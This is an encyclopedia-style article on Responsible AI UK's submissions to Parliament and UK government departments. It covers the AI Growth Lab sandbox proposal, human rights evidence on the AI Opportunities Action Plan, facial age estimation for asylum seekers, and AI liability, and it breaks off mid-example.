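# Responsible AI UK's policy advice to Parliament and the UK government

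## Responsible AI UK and how it prepares its advice

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a publicly funded research programme in which several British universities study how to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. It funds research projects, runs training and advises policymakers. Most of its public advice consists of written answers to questions that government departments or parliamentary committees have put to the public.

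The University of Southampton leads the programme. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, awarded the programme £31 million at its launch on 14 June 2023, according to the University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023). Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, is chief executive. His deputy is Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. Sana Khareghani of King's College London leads on policy and public engagement, according to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*. The other members are University College London, Queen's University Belfast and the universities of Nottingham, Glasgow and Swansea.

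Published accounts differ on how long the programme runs. King's gives five years, while UKRI's 2024 announcement, *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, gives four. UKRI's original funding call, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, gives the firmest dates, with the grant starting on 1 May 2023 and no spending allowed after 31 March 2028. UKRI added £4 million in 2024, which would explain why Responsible AI UK's *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants to support the UK’s Mission* gives a later total of £35 million.

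Policy advice was part of Responsible AI UK's remit from the start. In its funding call, UKRI told applicants that "policy influence and standards must be central to outputs" and asked them to include government departments in the consortium's partnerships or governance. The winning bid included a strand on public and policy engagement. In its summary of the grant, the University of Southampton also promised to "identify course corrections to national policy", so the applicants had told their funder in advance that they might criticise the government. In October 2023 a minister, Viscount Camrose, described this work to the House of Lords slightly more modestly, as "policy and public engagement aspirations" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

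### How advice reaches the state

A government department that wants outside views can publish a consultation, which sets out proposals and questions about them, or a call for evidence, which usually comes earlier, before ministers have decided what they want to do. Anyone may reply, and the department does not have to agree with any of the responses. For most of RAi UK's existence, the relevant department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI policy until the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke it up in July 2026 (*Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, Civil Service World, 2026).

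Responsible AI UK also advises Parliament, which scrutinises the government, partly through committees of MPs, peers, or both, as with the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR). A committee opens an inquiry, invites written evidence, and calls some people to give oral evidence by answering questions in person. It then publishes a report with recommendations. The government has two months to respond, as stated at the head of the JCHR's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), but it can reject every recommendation.

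Committee work is well documented. Responsible AI UK's written evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, has the public reference number RAI0049. Transcripts of oral evidence appear quickly. Those on the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) page came out nine days after the hearing.

Informal routes leave much less of a record. Researchers meet officials, brief committees in private and speak to all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), cross-party groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest and no official powers.

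### The procedure for a collective response

Responsible AI UK's *Advice on Consultations* gives researchers a checklist for preparing a collective response to a consultation in RAi UK's name. Researchers first email the programme, as early as possible, offering to lead or join the response. RAi UK then tells its network and tries to assemble a team from different universities and disciplines. The leader tells the chief executive's office that a response is coming, studies earlier responses for the format, and asks their home university for a DOI, a permanent identifier that keeps a document findable when web pages move.

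The finished draft goes to the chief executive and the deputy. Once either has approved it, the leader submits it and sends RAi UK the link and the DOI. RAi UK warns that a parliamentary inquiry can close a week after its call for evidence, so there may be little time for any of this. It advises writers to start with the most important things the government should do, give the reasons afterwards, and skip questions they have nothing to say about.

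A collective response must represent "the consensus view across the relevant researchers within RAi". RAi UK does not specify how a team should establish that consensus or which researchers are relevant. The checklist includes no vote and no rule for recording dissent.

None of this applies to project submissions, which come from researchers whom RAi UK funds, writing in their own project's name. RAi UK places "no constraints" on what they submit, though it asks them to acknowledge the grant and recommends a DOI. A project submission therefore gives the views of one team. The JCHR inquiry received both kinds. RAi UK sent evidence jointly with the Citizen-Centric AI Systems project, and PROBabLE Futures, a RAi UK project on AI in policing and the courts, sent its own. The procedure did not require anyone to reconcile the two submissions.

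### What consensus means in practice

RAi UK writes to the investigators on its funded projects and combines their responses. In February 2025, for example, Responsible AI UK (2025) answered DSIT's consultation on AI Management Essentials (AIME), a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations that develop or use AI, with what it called "a synthesis of the responses we received". The programme supports more than 150 researchers. The AIME response lists nine contributors, and the copyright response from later that month lists thirteen.

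Nine also appear on the January 2026 response to DSIT's call for evidence on the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for testing AI products under supervision with some rules temporarily relaxed. Five of the nine are RAi UK's leaders and centrally listed researchers, and the other four belong to a single project. Although the lists may be incomplete, this looks like agreement among the people who replied, which is weaker than agreement across the programme. Those who didn't reply may have agreed, or may have been too busy to respond.

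When the replies conflict, RAi UK usually reports the disagreement. Responsible AI UK (2025) clearly opposed the government's proposed copyright opt-out, under which developers could train AI on a work unless its rights holder objected. It took no position on licensing, reporting that some researchers wanted a tiered model while others were "sceptical about licensing structures". Asked whether the Growth Lab would make AI easier to develop or adopt, Responsible AI UK (2026) reported opinions ranging from no effect to somewhat easier. Some researchers also wanted an independent body outside government to run the Lab.

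Reporting these disagreements is honest, but it lets officials pick whichever side suits them. The phrase "RAi UK does not believe" commits the programme to a position, while "some RAi UK researchers" does not identify who holds the view. RAi UK does not say how many researchers "some" refers to, so it could mean two people or most of the team.

### The submissions

The table below covers submissions to UK bodies listed on Responsible AI UK's *Reports* page, with exact dates where the documents include them. It leaves out submissions to the United Nations and the European Commission, and responses by the TAS Hub. The hub was the centre of UKRI's earlier Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme and was a separate body from RAi UK, though they shared some people.

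| Date | Sent to | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | College of Policing | Data ethics and data-driven technologies | Project: PROBabLE Futures, with a centre at the Alan Turing Institute |
| 2024 | HMICFRS, the police inspectorate | Proposed inspection programme | Project: PROBabLE Futures |
| 3 February 2025 | DSIT | AIME self-assessment tool | Collective |
| 25 February 2025 | Intellectual Property Office, DSIT and the culture department | Copyright and AI | Collective |
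| 2025 | Ministry of Justice | Software-generated evidence in criminal proceedings | Project: PROBabLE Futures |
| 2025 | Independent Sentencing Review | Sentencing | Project: PROBabLE Futures |
| 2025 | Independent Review of the Criminal Courts | Criminal courts | Project: PROBabLE Futures |
| 2025 | JCHR | Human rights and AI regulation; oral evidence on 29 October | Collective, with Citizen-Centric AI Systems |
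| 2025 | JCHR | Human rights and AI regulation | Project: PROBabLE Futures |
| 7 January 2026 | DSIT | AI Growth Lab | Collective |
| No date listed | NHS | Approval pathway for medical technology | Collective |
| No date listed | Treasury Committee | AI in banking and financial services | Project: Techno-Regulatory AI Sandbox |

In June 2026 the Growth Lab response was the newest item on the page. Six of the seven project submissions come from PROBabLE Futures, so one team has supplied most of the criminal justice advice. The NHS response is unusual because it went out in RAi UK's name with one listed author, although the checklist asks for a team from several institutions.

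The list probably has gaps. Projects have no stated duty to tell RAi UK what they submit. Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025) also mentions early-career researchers coordinating a response on the government's Digital Inclusion Plan, but the page does not list it.

### Counting influence

According to the same annual report, UK national policymaking took up 75% of the programme's policy activity in 2024–25, and RAi UK's researchers had recorded 36 influences on policy by August 2025. They recorded these in Researchfish, an online system academics use to report the results of their grants to funders.

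Counts like these can show very roughly how much researchers across a programme deal with policymakers, but not whether a minister or an official decided anything differently as a result. The researchers make the entries themselves, for a funder that had asked for policy influence, and the category includes both a seat on an advisory committee and a change in the law. The annual report gives the total without listing the 36 entries, so readers cannot check for double counting or tell major entries from trivial ones. The 75% figure is also hard to assess, because RAi UK does not say how many activities it is based on or what counts as an activity.

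The report also names the parts of the state that RAi UK dealt with, but the public record of this contact is patchy. RAi UK published three responses to DSIT and gave written and oral evidence to the JCHR. The report lists the Home Office too, but no submission to it appears among RAi UK's reports. The closest public evidence of contact is that Marion Oswald, who leads PROBabLE Futures, joined the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, in 2024. The report mentions APPGs but does not name any. Among regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office is a partner in one RAi UK project, but no submission to it is listed, while PROBabLE Futures published a response to the police inspectorate.

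Two other contacts sound more consequential but are harder to check. Oswald privately briefed the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee. In May 2025 another project showed Abena Oppong-Asare, then a Cabinet Office minister, its toolkit for police use of AI, AI Accountability for Policing and Security (AIPAS). RAi UK reports that she began ministerial discussions about adopting it, but cites no document.

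### Independence

Until July 2026, UKRI sat under DSIT, the department RAi UK advised most often. UKRI also required that the programme's advisory board include a UKRI appointee. RAi UK's grant ends in 2028, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the people who might fund a successor. It shows signs of accommodating the government, at least in tone. It has advertised its collaboration grants as closely aligned with the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and one of its headings for 2026, "Breaking down barriers to opportunity", echoes a slogan of the Starmer government.

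The break-up of DSIT may have unintentionally loosened the link. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the change. If UKRI, which funds RAi UK, follows the science brief, the ministers who oversee it will no longer lead on AI strategy, though they will still belong to the same government.

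RAi UK's responses are evidence against the suspicion that it defers to the government. It opposed the copyright opt-out while the government was proposing it. It told DSIT that the Growth Lab plan gave no role to the people the trials would affect, and that fast-tracking permanent changes to the law risked overriding democratic checks. Neither UKRI nor DSIT has any part in the published sign-off procedure. The AIME and copyright responses also name the UKRI fund that pays for the programme, though the note about RAi UK at the end of the Growth Lab response omits it.

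Bias towards RAi UK's own work is easier to find. In its AIME response, RAi UK urged DSIT to align the questionnaire with existing tools that had "substantial usership", and singled out AIPAS, which its researchers were building. It disclosed their involvement in the next sentence. But AIPAS was still being finalised, so the claim about existing users could only have applied to the older European framework that AIPAS was based on.

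The Growth Lab response has a similar passage. RAi UK recommended participatory auditing, in which the people who use an AI system or are affected by its decisions help to check it for harm, and pointed DSIT to tools from Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM). PHAWM has about £3.5 million in funding from RAi UK and supplied the response's four project contributors. RAi UK discloses the connection by labelling PHAWM as its own project and naming the team. However, the suggestion that such methods could be a "gold standard" comes from PHAWM itself, and RAi UK does not compare them with rival methods. Officials may want to hear from the people who built a tool, since they know it well, but would need someone else to say whether it is the best available.

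RAi UK was equally open with DSIT that start-ups that came out of the programme could benefit from the Lab, and it asked for university-led firms to be made explicitly eligible. UKRI's 2024 announcement lists Ramchurn as chief executive of the climate technology firm Empati and chair of Sentient Sports. The contributor list on the Growth Lab response includes only his RAi UK and university posts.

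## Pro-innovation regulation and the AI Growth Lab

Britain has no general AI law. Its approach dates from March 2023, when the Conservative government published a white paper (a statement of planned policy) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators apply five principles to AI in their own fields, such as the medicines regulator for medical devices and the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data. The principles are safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means people can challenge a decision and get a remedy if it harmed them. None of the principles had legal force. Ministers feared that an early AI law would burden companies, though they considered later requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles.

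The consultation on the white paper closed on 21 June 2023, a week after the announcement of Responsible AI UK, which lists no response to it. Its chief executive, Gopal Ramchurn, then directed the TAS Hub and was one of fourteen contributors to the Hub's response, *AI regulation* (Krook, Downer and colleagues, 2023), which uses the title and question numbers of the white paper consultation. Six of the fourteen had also contributed to *A response to the call for evidence* (Onitiu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2023), which answered an earlier government paper with a name very similar to the white paper's.

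### The TAS Hub on light-touch regulation

The TAS Hub objected mainly to the government's planned "light touch" for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt for their own products. The TAS Hub argued that if the principles are loose, each developer can interpret them to suit its product. Once another firm, such as an insurer, has adapted the model, it may be unclear who is responsible for its mistakes. The Hub wanted developers to document that a model was "safe enough" before release, and independent auditors to check it against set thresholds.

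Its best example was a system for detecting welfare fraud in Rotterdam. Accenture, which built the system, said it was meant to uphold equality, but it was biased against people who could not speak Dutch. This is good evidence for independent audits but weaker evidence for new legislation, because the Netherlands already had binding laws on data protection and discrimination.

The Hub's most useful point came from a workshop on 22 May 2023, where regulators from several industries said they were short of technical experts on AI. That is a serious problem for a policy that relies on existing regulators to do nearly all the work, and the Hub warned that a regulatory sandbox would not work well unless regulators recruited more experts. It did not say how many regulators attended or how many experts they lacked. Other parts of the response are less convincing. For example, the Hub's praise for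 Snorkel AI's software was based largely on the company's own publications.

Krook, Williams and colleagues, again including Ramchurn, also sent evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that August (*AI large language models inquiry*, 2023). RAi UK existed by then, but they submitted the evidence in the TAS Hub's name, so neither document is a collective response from RAi UK.

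The government replied to the white paper consultation in February 2024. It kept the five principles, left them without legal force, and asked leading regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It also gave regulators a shared £10 million for AI skills and tools, which partly addressed the complaint about staff. Ministers accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding rules, but did not yet propose any.

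The framework is still in place under Labour, which has governed since July 2024. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). By December ministers had decided to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law, and hoped to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to reach that agreement (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

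### The proposal for an AI Growth Lab

Some of the rules that existing regulators enforce assume that a human will do the work. DSIT gave this as its main reason for the Growth Lab. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product in real conditions. In an advisory sandbox, regulators explain how the rules apply, but every rule stays in force. A sandbox with stronger powers can also modify a rule for participants or suspend it for a limited time (disapplication).

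DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposed the stronger kind of sandbox, covering many sectors at once. Parliament would pass an Act letting ministers create individual sandboxes through secondary legislation, which Parliament can reject but hardly ever amends. Each firm would get a licence with its own limits, and the Lab could end a trial at any time. If a trial went well, the Lab would recommend a permanent change to the rules.

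DSIT said that sandboxes could get products to market 40% faster and that participating companies could expect 6.6 times more investment. The 40% figure comes from a programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), so it may not apply in hospitals or planning offices. The investment figure may partly reflect selection, since a regulator may admit promising firms that would have attracted investors anyway.

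### Responsible AI UK's argument

RAi UK replied on 7 January 2026, DSIT's extended deadline. It welcomed sandboxes in principle but argued for a much more cautious one than proposed. It said that a single sandbox across sectors can get regulators to work together, but that many of the barriers companies complain about are rules they have misread, so the government should explain the rules before suspending any. It also argued that some laws are too important to suspend even for a trial, and that ministers should not use a successful trial to bypass Parliament.

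Responsible AI UK expected a shared set of basic requirements to stop regulators from making different demands for the same purpose and companies from seeking out the most lenient sandbox. RAi UK itself raised most of the objections to coordination. Regulators with different goals have to agree on entry tests, monitoring and much else before a joint trial can begin, which makes it slower than a trial under one regulator. They may also duplicate each other's work. RAi UK suggested that some rivalry between regulators could be healthy, though the paper it cited was about anti-corruption law in Brazil.

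Many products may not need coordination between regulators. In the European Commission's blockchain sandbox, which RAi UK offered as a model of independent management, each case involved about 1.5 regulators on average. If that average is right, at least half of the cases involved only one. Single-regulator trials have also continued in Britain. In November 2026, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced one for digital mental health products in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*.

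#### Misread rules and real prohibitions

RAi UK gives anonymised data as an example of organisations misreading a rule. UK GDPR, the main data protection law, does not cover truly anonymous data, yet organisations often protect it as if it identified people and refuse to share it. An exemption would not help, because there is no rule to suspend.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because whether hospital records are anonymous depends on whether someone could use other information to link them back to patients. A hospital that isn't sure has good reason to be careful. RAi UK gave no figures for how often organisations get this wrong. Its evidence from finance is better. Respondents to a Bank of England and FCA discussion paper asked for clearer definitions of bias and fairness under equality law and the FCA's consumer rules.

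But some rules do forbid useful products. DSIT pointed out that the regulations on medical radiation require a registered health professional to take responsibility for interpreting each scan. AI software cannot register as a professional, so it cannot do this alone however accurate it becomes, and better guidance would not change that.

Responsible AI UK repeated the OECD's distinction between rules that are costly to follow, rules that are uncertain and rules that prohibit a product outright. Guidance helps mainly with uncertain rules, so "clarify before suspending" is good advice when a rule is unclear. But if a rule clearly prohibits a product, a company could spend months with an advice service and be no closer to a trial.

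#### The laws a trial could not touch

DSIT had already proposed "red lines" around consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. RAi UK agreed and went further. Its list of protected laws includes:

- the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010 and protections against discrimination and harassment at work;
- the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 and the Freedom of Information Act 2000;
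- consumer protection law, with an exception for some product-safety rules;
- laws against money laundering and the financing of terrorism;
- environmental standards;
- the principles of UK GDPR and the rights it gives individuals, although trials could simplify some procedures.

The exception concerns the General Product Safety Regulations 2005. It is unclear how their term "safe product" applies to AI, so Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) would allow trials of modified requirements as long as any harm was reversible. Where harm could be irreversible, as with robots, safety standards would stay as they are. This distinction is sensible, but the executive summary leaves out the trials RAi UK would allow. It says that safety standards should not be relaxed where harm could be irreversible, and that consumer safety legislation should never be modified. An official who read only the summary would get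 a stricter rule than the one RAi UK proposed.

The environmental entry is too broad. RAi UK justifies it on the grounds that environmental harm is irreversible, which is true of extinction, but some polluted streams can recover. DSIT wanted to test AI on environmental impact assessments, the long documents that accompany large planning applications. A trial could change who drafts these assessments without lowering any environmental standard.

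RAi UK named one group of rules that a trial could relax, those that require a person to carry out a task. It said a supervised trial could let AI work alone if the AI can match or exceed human performance. The trial would need clear measures of success, a way to stop immediately, and other safeguards to replace the human.

#### Oversight, redress and the public

Responsible AI UK asked for an oversight committee, set up by law, that would include independent experts as well as regulators. It also wanted public reporting and a record of the harms that trials risked or caused. It said companies given legal exemptions must remain liable for any damage, and consumers must have a way to claim compensation. DSIT had taken a similar position, saying that existing routes to redress would stay open.

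RAi UK's most distinctive proposal was for people's panels at UK level and in the devolved nations. Members of the public would help to set the Lab's principles and scrutinise its work. Users would also carry out their own audits, because they may notice harms that engineers miss. The project that supplied this idea makes tools for such audits. There is a strong case for including the people whose protection a trial reduces, especially since DSIT had given them no role. But RAi UK did not explain how to choose the panels, or whether a panel could stop a trial that the regulators wanted to continue. Without that power, a panel could easily be consulted without affecting the decision.

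#### Permanent changes

RAi UK concluded that fast-tracking permanent reforms after a successful trial could override democratic checks. It drew on the law scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who argues that legal experiments are often badly designed and can give a political decision a false air of objectivity. RAi UK did not completely oppose a quicker process, but said it would be easier to justify for the detailed regulations of one sector than for an Act of Parliament, and preferably after several trials.

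BILETA (2026), an association of technology lawyers, told DSIT nearly the opposite. It wanted the Lab to convert evidence from trials into "streamlined, dynamic secondary legislation". The argument for speed is that a product can pass its trial and become illegal again the next day, when the exemption runs out. A small company might not survive a wait of two or three years for Parliament to act. Temporarily extending the exemption would solve much of this problem without making the change permanent, but RAi UK did not discuss this option.

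RAi UK's researchers gave DSIT differing answers on whether the Lab would help. RAi UK attributed the disagreement partly to confusion over the name "Growth Lab" and partly to mixed research on sandboxes. Some studies find more investment and faster learning by regulators. Others find that lax entry rules let companies exploit the scheme for little public benefit.

### An invented example: software that reads X-rays

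Suppose a company has developed software to read chest X-rays and wants it to report normal scans without a radiologist. The company and the numbers below are invented, but the sign-off rule is the real one that DSIT described.

The company believes two rules stand in its way. It thinks data protection law prevents hospitals from sharing old, anonymised scans, and it knows that a registered professional must take responsibility for each report. RAi UK would send it to an advice service first. If the scans are truly anonymous, data protection law doesn't stop hospitals from sharing them. The sign-off rule would still apply, so the company has a case for a trial that would suspend only that rule, and only for scans the software classifies as normal. Equality law and data protection principles would still apply, and the company would still be liable.

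RAi UK's conditions conflict here. Radiologist sign-off is a rule requiring a human to act, so a trial may relax it. But it is also a safety standard, and a missed tumour can cause irreversible harm, so by the same conditions the trial should leave it in place. RAi UK does not say which condition takes priority. The trial could give patients their results at once and have a radiologist check every scan within two days. A mistake would then usually cause a delay of up to two days, which would rarely do irreversible harm, but the radiologists would save no time.

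To save time, radiologists would have to recheck only a sample of the scans. Suppose the software clears 6,000 scans as normal and misses six tumours. If radiologists recheck a random tenth of those scans, each missed tumour has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, and the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. RAi UK proposed tracking how often human reviewers correct the AI, but in this trial that measure would more likely than not show no missed tumours.

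Suppose that long-term follow-up finds all six tumours the software missed, and that radiologists missed nine in a similar batch. With numbers this small, the difference of three could easily be chance, which supports RAi UK's preference for several trials before a permanent change. A patients' panel might ask which groups the six patients belonged to, and whether they had known that no doctor had read their scan first. The company would owe the six patients compensation.

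When the trial ends, radiologists go back to signing every report until Parliament approves a change. The sign-off rule is in regulations rather than an Act, so RAi UK might accept a quicker procedure in this case.

### What the government decided in 2026

The AI Growth Lab would need an Act of Parliament to suspend laws. In March 2026 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, urged ministers to introduce a single AI bill for all sectors, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026). The government chose a narrower route in May, when it used the King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, to announce sandbox powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *New regulatory sandbox powers*.

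The UK government launched an advisory Growth Lab on 8 June, without waiting for the bill. It begins with legal services, where four regulatory bodies help companies understand the existing rules. Legal requirements "will remain the same", according to the government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. The first group was to have 10 to 12 participants for up to nine months, with applications closing on 27 September (MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026)).

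The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) set out the plan for the stronger powers a month later. In September the Chancellor, John Healey, promised to have the powers ready the following year, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). The table compares these plans with RAi UK's advice.

| RAi UK's advice, January 2026 | The government's published plans, June to September 2026 |
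|---|---|
| Explain existing rules before suspending any | Advisory Lab launched first; powers to suspend rules to follow |
| Name the laws that no trial may touch | A general promise to maintain "standards and protections"; no laws named |
| An oversight committee set up by law, with independent experts | "Regulatory oversight"; no committee described |
| People's panels and audits by users | Neither mentioned |
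| Companies liable, with compensation for harm | Responsibilities and protections "set out upfront"; no details on compensation |
| Power to stop a trial immediately | Power to pause or stop a trial if risks emerge |
| No fast track round Parliament | Ministers could "lay legislation" to make changes permanent |
| University start-ups explicitly eligible | Open to firms of every size; universities not mentioned |

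The government's decision to start with advice is the clearest match with RAi UK's response, but it is weak evidence of influence. The government would probably have started there anyway, because it needed an Act to suspend rules but not to explain them. It said that legal services came first because of strong industry demand, supported by evidence from DSIT's consultation, in which RAi UK was one respondent among others. DSIT had promised to publish a summary of the responses, which might have shown how many respondents wanted the same thing. In a written parliamentary answer on 5 June, a minister made no commitment when asked about plans to publish a response.

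The July plan's wording suggests that permanent changes would be made through secondary legislation, which is faster than a bill, because ministers usually "lay" secondary legislation and "introduce" bills. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the government's material accompanying the King's Speech also referred to "the swift rollout of reforms" after trials. Parliament would still have some say, but it probably wouldn't get the chance to amend each change, which RAi UK's argument implies it should have. The red lines could still appear in the Act itself, as DSIT originally intended.

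In the same September announcement, HM Treasury reported new advice to ministers that public consultations are "not always required". Ministers have encouraged departments to find other ways to hear from experts and the public. RAi UK has given most of its advice to departments through consultations, so it may have fewer opportunities to respond in future.

### Evidence on finance and medical technology

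Two smaller submissions deal with sectors that the Growth Lab might cover. The Techno-Regulatory AI Sandbox project (TRAIS), which RAi UK funds, sent evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee for its inquiry into AI in banking and financial services. RAi UK lists the contributors to this evidence as researchers at King's College London and three Indian institutions. One of them, Isabela Parisio of King's, also worked on the Growth Lab response.

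A. Bergin wrote RAi UK's response to the NHS on a proposed "integrated, rules-based medtech pathway". In the later Growth Lab response, RAi UK's health working group listed government purchasing rules, overlapping regulatory requirements, a lack of accepted standards, and investors' fear of regulation as the obstacles to using AI in health and care. RAi UK thought sandboxes might help with some of these. However, suspending one clinical rule for a trial would not change the purchasing rules a hospital must follow to buy the product.

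## Human rights, liability and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Before DSIT proposed the Growth Lab, the technology investor Matt Clifford had suggested something similar in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Ministers commissioned the plan soon after the 2024 election and published it on 13 January 2025. Clifford made 50 recommendations for building up computing power, data and skills, getting public services and companies to use AI, and helping British firms compete with the leading developers. For example, he wanted 20 times as much public computing capacity for AI research by 2030 and at least five public datasets opened to AI developers. The government published its response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on the same day and agreed with most of the recommendations. It only partly agreed with his proposals for a British media dataset and for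 graduate visas, and it referred copyright reform to a consultation.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights later asked whether the plan did enough to safeguard human rights. In September 2025, Responsible AI UK answered that it did not, in evidence (RAI0049) written with the Citizen-Centric AI Systems project, a research fellowship at the University of Southampton. Seven of the eight authors work at Southampton, although Responsible AI UK's checklist includes having a team from different universities.

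### What RAi UK found missing from the plan

RAi UK welcomed the plan's general aim but objected that Clifford emphasised growth, competitiveness and trust while neglecting accountability, redress, dignity and equality. It wanted him to explain how historical data could distort decisions about hiring, lending and health. It also doubted that retraining would help everyone who lost a job to AI, since some would lack the qualifications for the new jobs.

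RAi UK's most specific objection was that Clifford had not explained how the government would respect the consent of people whose data it already held. He had told the government to consider privacy, ethics and data protection when choosing which public datasets to open. Someone who gave a hospital information years ago could hardly have agreed to AI research that nobody had thought of yet. However, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and public bodies often rely on the others. RAi UK could have asked how people would find out about the new use of their data and whether they could refuse it. It also overlooked Clifford's suggestion of synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones.

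RAi UK said the plan had no way for people to challenge an AI decision, no outside body to protect their rights, and no accountability measures for when something went wrong. On the last point, it overlooked Clifford's suggestion in the plan that a central body could license sandbox trials and take on "liability for all related risks". That body could afford to compensate an injured person, but taxpayers would be paying for a company's mistake.

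Clifford also wanted more support for the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) a month later. RAi UK called the support a step in the right direction, but said AISI concentrates on misuse and on attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A recruitment tool could pass such tests and still reject qualified women. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told the JCHR that AISI had explicitly dropped algorithmic bias from its agenda. The Equality and Human Rights Commission is responsible for tackling discrimination, but Birtwistle said that by its own account it lacks the money to respond fully to AI.

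Clifford recommended that the government adopt AI through an approach he called "scan, pilot, scale", in which officials would look for promising tools, quickly build or buy small trials, and expand the ones that worked. RAi UK thought this speed could conflict with the responsible-innovation principles of its funder, UKRI, under which innovators should involve the people a technology affects. It was willing to accept the approach if the government followed those principles.

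This was a little unfair to Clifford, who had also asked for robust evaluation, published results and attention to users' needs from the outset. RAi UK missed a bigger problem, which was that Clifford wanted purchasing controls to increase with the size of the investment. Cost is a poor guide to harm, since a cheap tool can help decide whether the state treats a teenager as a child.

### Whether existing law is enough

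RAi UK's complaint that Clifford's plan lacks rights language is weak. Ministers could reply that a growth plan doesn't need to repeat the law. The Human Rights Act 1998 already forbids public authorities to breach people's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Equality Act 2010 already bans discrimination by employers and service providers. The plan changed neither Act, and a promise to obey them would have added no protection.

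Its complaint about missing procedures is much stronger, because people often cannot use the rights they have. A job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain. Birtwistle told the JCHR that a legal analysis for his institute found that the ways of enforcing data and human rights would fail most people in most cases. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, but none is dedicated to it.

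Birtwistle's example of police facial recognition supports both sides. In the Bridges case in 2020, judges ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, and set out what would make it lawful. Existing law worked, but only after the police had scanned people's faces. Five years later, police forces were still complaining that the law was unclear. Since Clifford was advising the state to adopt AI much faster, he could reasonably have included a way to appeal against its mistakes.

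### Estimating age from a face

RAi UK's main example of a risk to human rights was facial age estimation, in which software trained on millions of images estimates a person's age from their face. In July 2025 the government announced plans to use it for asylum seekers who say they are under 18 when officials dispute their age. RAi UK wrote that the borders inspector had found this to be the most cost-effective option, but its witness later attributed the finding to the Home Office, the department that wanted the tool.

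The argument against the software is that it may mistake a traumatised child for an adult, because it relies on features such as skin texture and bone structure. Children who have lived through trauma often show biological signs of ageing, and violence, malnutrition and harsh surroundings can have similar effects. Such a mistake could lead officials to deny a child the protection owed to children, and retraumatise them in the process. Without calling for a ban, RAi UK described the technology as experimental and asked the government to proceed cautiously, in line with the child's best interests under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

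An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. If the software's estimates were normally distributed around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years, it would judge 37% of children aged exactly 17 to be 18 or over. If hardship made those children look two years older, the figure would be 63%. Officials could reduce these figures to about 2% and 9% by treating people as adults only when the estimate reached 23. The software would still misjudge the traumatised children four times as often as the others, and officials would accept more adults as children.

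There is little evidence for the middle step. The review that RAi UK cites, by Colich and colleagues in 2020, covered early puberty, ageing in cells and changes in the brain, none of which shows how old a face looks. The government could test the claim directly by running the software on young refugees whose ages are documented. RAi UK cites a report by refugee charities on the Home Office's existing mistakes about age, but it doesn't compare the software with current practice. That comparison is needed because software that makes serious errors could still be better than an official's guess.

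### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

RAi UK wanted liability to cover the whole life of a system, from the initial requirements through design, development and deployment to maintenance. Software keeps changing after purchase, and users alter it through their settings, so several people may have contributed to a harmful result. RAi UK also argued that traditional liability assumes a chain of causes leading back to a human decision. An autonomous system can break that chain, because its developer may set only a general goal and leave the system to work out the steps.

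It therefore asked for rules that cover both backward-looking accountability and forward-looking responsibility. Accountability means finding out which action by the AI led to the harm and when that action occurred. Investigators would list the potential causes and then identify the actual one. Responsibility means working out how to prevent similar harm.

RAi UK gave the example of a software update sent to every user in the UK, after which someone suffers harm. The developer is the obvious party to blame and, according to RAi UK, would probably be liable in most such cases. But a closer look may show that one user's settings triggered the failure.

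Suppose the product is a machine that dispenses pills at home. Its user, Joan, has set it to delay her morning dose if she is asleep. After the update, it skips the dose altogether and she falls ill. An investigator tries all four combinations of software and settings:

| | Standard settings | Joan's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | Works | Works |
| New software | Works | Fails |

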